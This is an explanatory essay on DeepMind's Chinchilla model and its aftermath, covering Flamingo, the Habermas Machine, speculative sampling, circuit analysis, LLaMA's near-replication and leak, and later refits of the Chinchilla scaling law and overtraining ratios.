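In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) built a system on Chinchilla that could take pictures and video as input. They left Chinchilla's weights unchanged and inserted new layers between the existing ones. A separate image model turned each picture into numbers, another component condensed these to 64 visual tokens, and the new layers let Chinchilla use the tokens to predict the next word. Each new layer had a gate that started at zero and opened during training, so the system initially gave the same output as Chinchilla. This design protected what Chinchilla had already learned, but training the new layers required access to Chinchilla's weights because the training signal had to pass back through the old layers.

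The team tested Flamingo on 16 tasks, giving it at most 32 worked examples of each. On six of them, it beat the best systems that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task, typically with about 1,000 times as much task-specific data. It scored 57.8% on OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures that require outside knowledge, against 54.4% for the best fine-tuned system. On VQAv2, a more general set of questions about pictures, it was well behind, with 67.6% against 80.2%. Versions built on smaller Chinchilla models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, scored 57.1% and 60.4% on VQAv2. The larger language model probably accounts for much of the full model's lead over them, though the team had also enlarged the new layers.

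Another group at DeepMind used Chinchilla to look for common ground between people who disagree. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit. A fine-tuned Chinchilla generated 16 possible consensus statements from these opinions. A reward model, also made from Chinchilla, predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, and the system picked the one with the best predicted result for the group.

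Participants preferred these statements to those from models that had only been prompted more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. In some rounds the team secretly left out one or two people's opinions. Those people were more likely to disagree with the result, so the statements did depend on what the group had written. The system could aim for the highest average agreement or for the highest agreement from the least satisfied member, but this choice made no reliable difference to the ratings.

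This work led to the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Science, 2024). They again fine-tuned Chinchilla to write the statements and to predict people's preferences. Participants could now criticise the winning statement, and the system revised it in response. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time.

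The team also compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six, and participants preferred the system's statements 56% of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants who got some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result is weak evidence about professional mediators. The system's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the team adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as a summary of the group's opinions. DeepMind published this study two and a half years after it announced Chinchilla.

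### Faster text and a look inside the model

Chinchilla produces text slowly because the chips have to read all its weights from memory for every new token. Checking several tokens at once takes little longer than producing one, so *speculative sampling* uses a small, fast draft model to propose the next few tokens. Chinchilla then calculates in a single pass how likely it would have been to choose each of them.

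If Chinchilla gives a token in the draft at least as high a probability as the draft model did, the program keeps it. Otherwise, the program keeps it with a probability equal to Chinchilla's probability divided by the draft model's. For example, if the draft model gave a token 50% and Chinchilla gives it 30%, the program has a 60% chance of keeping it. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement from the tokens to which Chinchilla gives a higher probability than the draft model did, and discards the rest of the draft. These rules exactly correct for the differences between the two models, so the text has the same distribution as if Chinchilla had written it alone. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023), DeepMind researchers used the method to make Chinchilla 2 to 2.5 times faster without changing its weights.

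The study that depended most on access to the weights was *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). Lieberum and colleagues tested whether circuit analysis, which traces a model's behaviour to particular internal parts, still works on a model of Chinchilla's size. Researchers had mostly tried it on much smaller models. The team studied how Chinchilla gets from identifying the text of the right answer to outputting its letter in multiple-choice questions, the format of the MMLU test on which it had done so well.

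DeepMind researchers used activation patching on Chinchilla, copying an internal value from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changed. This and two other standard techniques worked at 70 billion parameters, and the team used them to find a small set of parts, including attention heads, that drive the model's choice of letter in multiple-choice questions. Some heads seemed to represent an answer's position in the list, such as "third item". But when the team replaced the usual letters with random ones, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did, so the team still lacked a full explanation of even this narrow skill.

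### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can check parts of this work without Chinchilla. Anyone can verify the mathematics of speculative sampling or try it on another model. The Sparrow team published its 200 fact-checked conversations with the ratings, so readers can judge whether the team graded them fairly. Researchers can repeat the training methods on open-weight models. If they get similar results, the methods probably don't depend on anything peculiar to Chinchilla.

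Without access to Chinchilla itself, nobody outside DeepMind could have new testers attack Sparrow, look for biases the team had not measured, or find out whether the attention heads Lieberum studied do something else on other questions. DeepMind's teams chose which questions to ask, though there is little reason to suspect them of hiding failures, since they reported unwelcome results, including Sparrow's increased bias and the incomplete explanation of the attention heads.

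A developer can give outsiders some of that choice by running their tests for them. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, outsiders designed the tasks and DeepMind ran them on Chinchilla. This approach keeps the weights secure and requires little of the developer, but it suits only tests that consist of questions and answers. Outsiders could not have built Flamingo or traced Chinchilla's attention heads this way.

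## How outsiders rebuilt and checked the result

Anyone with enough chips could use DeepMind's published method to train a similar model, and Meta did so within a year. One of the first written reactions came in April 2022, when Jack Clark wrote in issue 290 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that the finding would "change how most developers of large-scale models approach training". He expected language models to get much better without costing more to develop. He also quoted the DeepMind team's guess that bigger datasets help only when the text is good.

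Some early readers concluded that nobody would have a reason to train a larger model for years. At 20 tokens per parameter, doubling a model's size also doubles the text it needs, so compute grows with the square of the size. Google's PaLM, which appeared days later, had 540 billion parameters. At that ratio, it would have needed about 60 times Chinchilla's compute. Google had trained it on only 768 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter, and must have started well before DeepMind's paper came out.

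PaLM's lead over Chinchilla was consistent with the scaling law, because Google had used so much more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues said their methods predicted that PaLM would outperform Chinchilla even if trained on the same text. Their published formula gives a loss of 1.92 for PaLM, 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the smaller model they would have trained with PaLM's compute budget.

The paper's implications for forecasts of AI progress were less clear. In The Alignment Newsletter (2022), Rohin Shah thought that anyone extrapolating from past progress should expect advanced AI sooner, since the same compute now produced more capability. But some forecasters estimated how many parameters an advanced AI would need, then calculated the cost of training it. Chinchilla's rule made a model of any given size more expensive to train, so those forecasters would expect advanced AI later unless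 they also lowered their parameter estimates.

### LLaMA, the nearest counterpart

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, presented four Meta models inspired by Chinchilla's scaling law:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 35.1% |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 46.9% |
| LLaMA 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 57.8% |
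| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 63.4% |

Meta's largest LLaMA model is close to a copy of Chinchilla. It has the same width and the same number of layers, attention heads and training tokens, and by the 6ND estimate its training used about 7% less compute. Training took Meta about 21 days on 2,048 chips. Meta also changed the design by borrowing three newer features from other models.

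The bigger difference was that Meta used only publicly available text: 67% from Common Crawl (an archive of web pages), 15% from C4, and the rest from code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Outsiders could therefore gather roughly the same collection, which they couldn't do with DeepMind's MassiveText.

| Test | Chinchilla | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
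| MMLU | 67.5% | 63.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| PIQA | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 74.9% | 77.0% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7% | 85.3% |
| Natural Questions (64 examples given) | 35.5% | 39.9% |
| TriviaQA (filtered questions, 5 examples given) | 64.1% | 72.6% |

Meta's team took Chinchilla's scores from DeepMind's paper, so small differences may come from how each team ran the tests. But LLaMA is ahead on everything here except MMLU. Touvron and colleagues thought it might have trailed on MMLU because they had only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the developers of Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM had used up to 2 terabytes of books. That seems plausible for a test of academic subjects, though the team did not try adding more books. Brief training on instructions raised LLaMA's MMLU score to 68.9%, but Chinchilla's score is for a model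 without such training.

The two models also had similar weaknesses. On Winogender, the pronoun test, LLaMA 65B got 77.5% right overall and Chinchilla 78.3%. When the right answer contradicted the stereotype about a job, LLaMA scored 75.0% for female pronouns and 63.3% for male ones, and Chinchilla scored 76.7% and 62.5%. Different teams trained the models on different text, so this bias probably had little to do with DeepMind's particular data. Researchers could study it in LLaMA almost as well as in Chinchilla.

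LLaMA shows that the paper and public text were enough to build a model of about Chinchilla's quality. It is weaker evidence for the scaling law, because Meta did not also train a larger model on less text with the same compute. Google came closer to testing the value of more text when it trained a 62-billion-parameter PaLM for longer, which raised the model's MMLU score from 55.1% to 62.8%, according to the scores Touvron and colleagues collected.

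In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered LLaMA's weights under a noncommercial licence and said it would decide case by case which researchers got access. It wanted to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", but also repeated the argument it had made for sharing OPT with researchers.

These controls lasted about a week. On 3 March 2023 somebody on the forum 4chan posted a link to download LLaMA, and copies spread through online AI communities. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* described this as the first time a major technology company's confidential AI model had leaked to the public. In June the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law wrote to Meta about the model's "unrestrained availability" and asked how the company had assessed the risk of releasing it and what it had done to prevent abuse.

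### Other developers try the rule

The chip company Cerebras tested the rule more directly. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained seven models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters at about 20 tokens per parameter, and released the weights and code. They trained on the Pile and found that roughly 20 tokens per parameter gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute on this dataset too. A scaling law fitted to the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters predicted the loss of the 13-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%.

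Dey and colleagues also compared their models with Pythia, an open family whose developers had trained every size on about 300 billion tokens. The smaller Pythia models, which had far more than 20 tokens per parameter, had clearly higher losses than Cerebras's law predicted for the same compute. The largest, with 12 billion parameters and about 25 tokens for each, was only 0.3% above the prediction. (The team believed LLaMA 13B was better than its own largest model because Meta had trained it on four times as much text, but could not get access to test it.)

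Google checked the result for PaLM 2, released in 2023, and also found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. Its researchers had DeepMind's result for comparison, but their check is still useful because they did their own training runs.

DeepMind kept Chinchilla's weights, but knowledge of the method also spread as researchers changed jobs. Arthur Mensch, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, left DeepMind and co-founded the French company Mistral AI in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on LLaMA. Mistral released open-weight models, including Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and Mistral Large 2 in July 2024.

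### Recovering the data from a figure

All of these developers relied on the general rule. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI checked the statistics behind it. They wanted to redo DeepMind's third method, which fits one formula for loss to all the runs. DeepMind had not published the losses of those runs, but it had published a scatter plot in which each point was a model.

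The team downloaded the paper and converted the plot to a format that lists the position and colour of every point. A point's position gave the model's size and compute, from which the team could work out the number of tokens, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so the losses were accurate to about 0.01. The team recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and left out five with very little text for their size, whose losses were oddly high. Fitting the same formula to the other 240 gave:

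L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

| | DeepMind's fit | Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Best model size grows as compute to the power of | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

DeepMind's version fitted the recovered points badly. Rounding caused much of the error. The paper rounded the exponent for data to 0.28, while notes left in its source files gave 0.2849. With 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term about 13% too large. The fit was still significantly worse with the unrounded values, so something else had to be wrong.

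Besiroglu and colleagues also objected to the paper's confidence intervals. Hoffmann's team had put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. With 240 runs, Besiroglu's team got an 80% interval about 50 times as wide, at about 0.05. Uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the one from Hoffmann's team would have required about 600,000 runs.

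Sebastian Borgeaud, another of the paper's lead authors, replied that the team had made a mistake in the fitting. The program that searched for the best constants was supposed to stop once further changes hardly affected the total error. The team had given it the average error per run instead of the sum, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so it stopped too early. It also stopped too early when the team refitted resampled data to measure the uncertainty. The constants barely moved from their starting values, so the estimates seemed to agree almost perfectly.

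This also explains most of the disagreement among DeepMind's three methods. Hoffmann's team had attributed it to how the third method treated outliers and to a bend in the data, but the corrected third method agrees with the other two. Under the new formula, the best model for Chinchilla's compute has about 73 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's 70 billion.

The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which cuts Chinchilla's predicted advantage to about half of what it was. The mistake did not affect Chinchilla's better test scores, which DeepMind had measured directly.

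Besiroglu and colleagues' results therefore still supported a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, but with much more uncertainty than the Chinchilla paper had suggested. For training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, they could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40.

### Later work on the fitting methods

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how wrong DeepMind's parameter counts could have been without changing the result. If every count were off by the same percentage, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters would change, but it would still be the same for small and large compute budgets. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model made the best ratio rise or fall with compute, because the addition hardly affects a large model's count but can greatly inflate a small one's. The errors had to be fairly large to matter, and the team concluded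 that developers could still rely on Chinchilla.

The choice of method can still cost a developer money. Czech and colleagues recovered the data behind Meta's Llama 3 405B from a figure, much as Epoch AI had done with Chinchilla's. Meta had used DeepMind's second method, which fits a parabola for each compute budget. Compared with a direct fit of the loss formula, it gave about 60% too many tokens and too small a model. Czech and colleagues estimated that this wasted 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million (with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million). Removing the runs most likely to bias the method eliminated nearly all of the difference. They recommend the third method, the one DeepMind got wrong, with a more reliable way of finding the constants.

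In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of only 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. They found no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings for each model size. A law became visible with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. How they counted parameters made little difference. This suggests that poor tuning can distort a scaling law more than inconsistent parameter counting does, at least in very small models. Chinchilla's smallest models, however, were about ten times larger than Lourie's smallest, and larger models are less sensitive to their training settings.

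The formula may also be too simple. It has separate terms for model size and data, so more text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a formula in which model size and data interact. On one large set of runs, which Chinchilla's formula already fit closely, the new formula cut the error by about two-thirds when predicting larger models and by more than half when predicting longer training. The improvement was small when model size and training length both went well beyond the fitted range.

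### Training past the compute-optimal point

Most developers of open-weight models now train on far more than the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla's rule recommends. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of tokens to parameters grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025, when recent models used about 20 times the recommended amount.

Training a small model on more data than Chinchilla's rule suggests is mostly a decision about running costs, which the scaling law leaves out. Touvron and colleagues at Meta gave this reason for doing so. Under the rule, a model with 10 billion parameters should be trained on 200 billion tokens, but their 7B model was still improving after a trillion. That result is consistent with the rule, which implies only that a larger model would have made better use of the same training compute.

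Under Epoch AI's corrected formula, a model with half as many parameters as Chinchilla would need about 3.65 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. Training it would take 30% more compute. But running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model would use about 70 billion fewer operations per token. This saving would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use.

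The Cerebras results include Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model and Cerebras's own 6.7-billion-parameter model, which used almost the same training compute. Cerebras's model had the lower loss (1.704 against 1.720), as Chinchilla's rule predicts, but the two had nearly equal average accuracy on seven common-sense tests (51.2% for Cerebras and 51.3% for Pythia). Most companies would rather run the Pythia model because it is less than half the size.

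The ratios in Epoch AI's table of open-weight models vary a lot:

| Model | Date | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (unreleased) | March 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 39 | 39 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 235 | 235 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 248 | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 22 | 400 |
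| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 484 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 438 | 438 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Their ratio of training tokens to parameters is close to Chinchilla's if all parameters are counted, but at least 20 times Chinchilla's if only the active ones are. DeepMind fitted its scaling law to models that use every parameter for every token, so neither count gives a fair test of it.

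Llama 3 70B is the same size as Chinchilla, but Meta trained it on more than ten times as much text. Meta trained the larger Llama 3.1 405B on only 39 tokens per parameter. Czech and colleagues say developers commonly overtrain their small and medium models deliberately but often keep the largest near the compute-optimal point. Even the ratio of 39 may be partly due to a fitting error. If Meta chose the model's size from its own fit, correcting the 60% overestimate of tokens would lower the ratio to about 15.

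Evidence against the rule would have to come from models that reached a lower loss with the same training compute but a different ratio of tokens to parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek found evidence of this kind when it fitted its own scaling laws in 2024. As Besiroglu and colleagues report, DeepSeek agreed that model size and data should grow roughly in proportion, but found that the best ratio depended on the quality of the text. Better text favored a larger model trained on fewer tokens. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter therefore depends partly on the text DeepMind used, although Cerebras got about the same number on the Pile.
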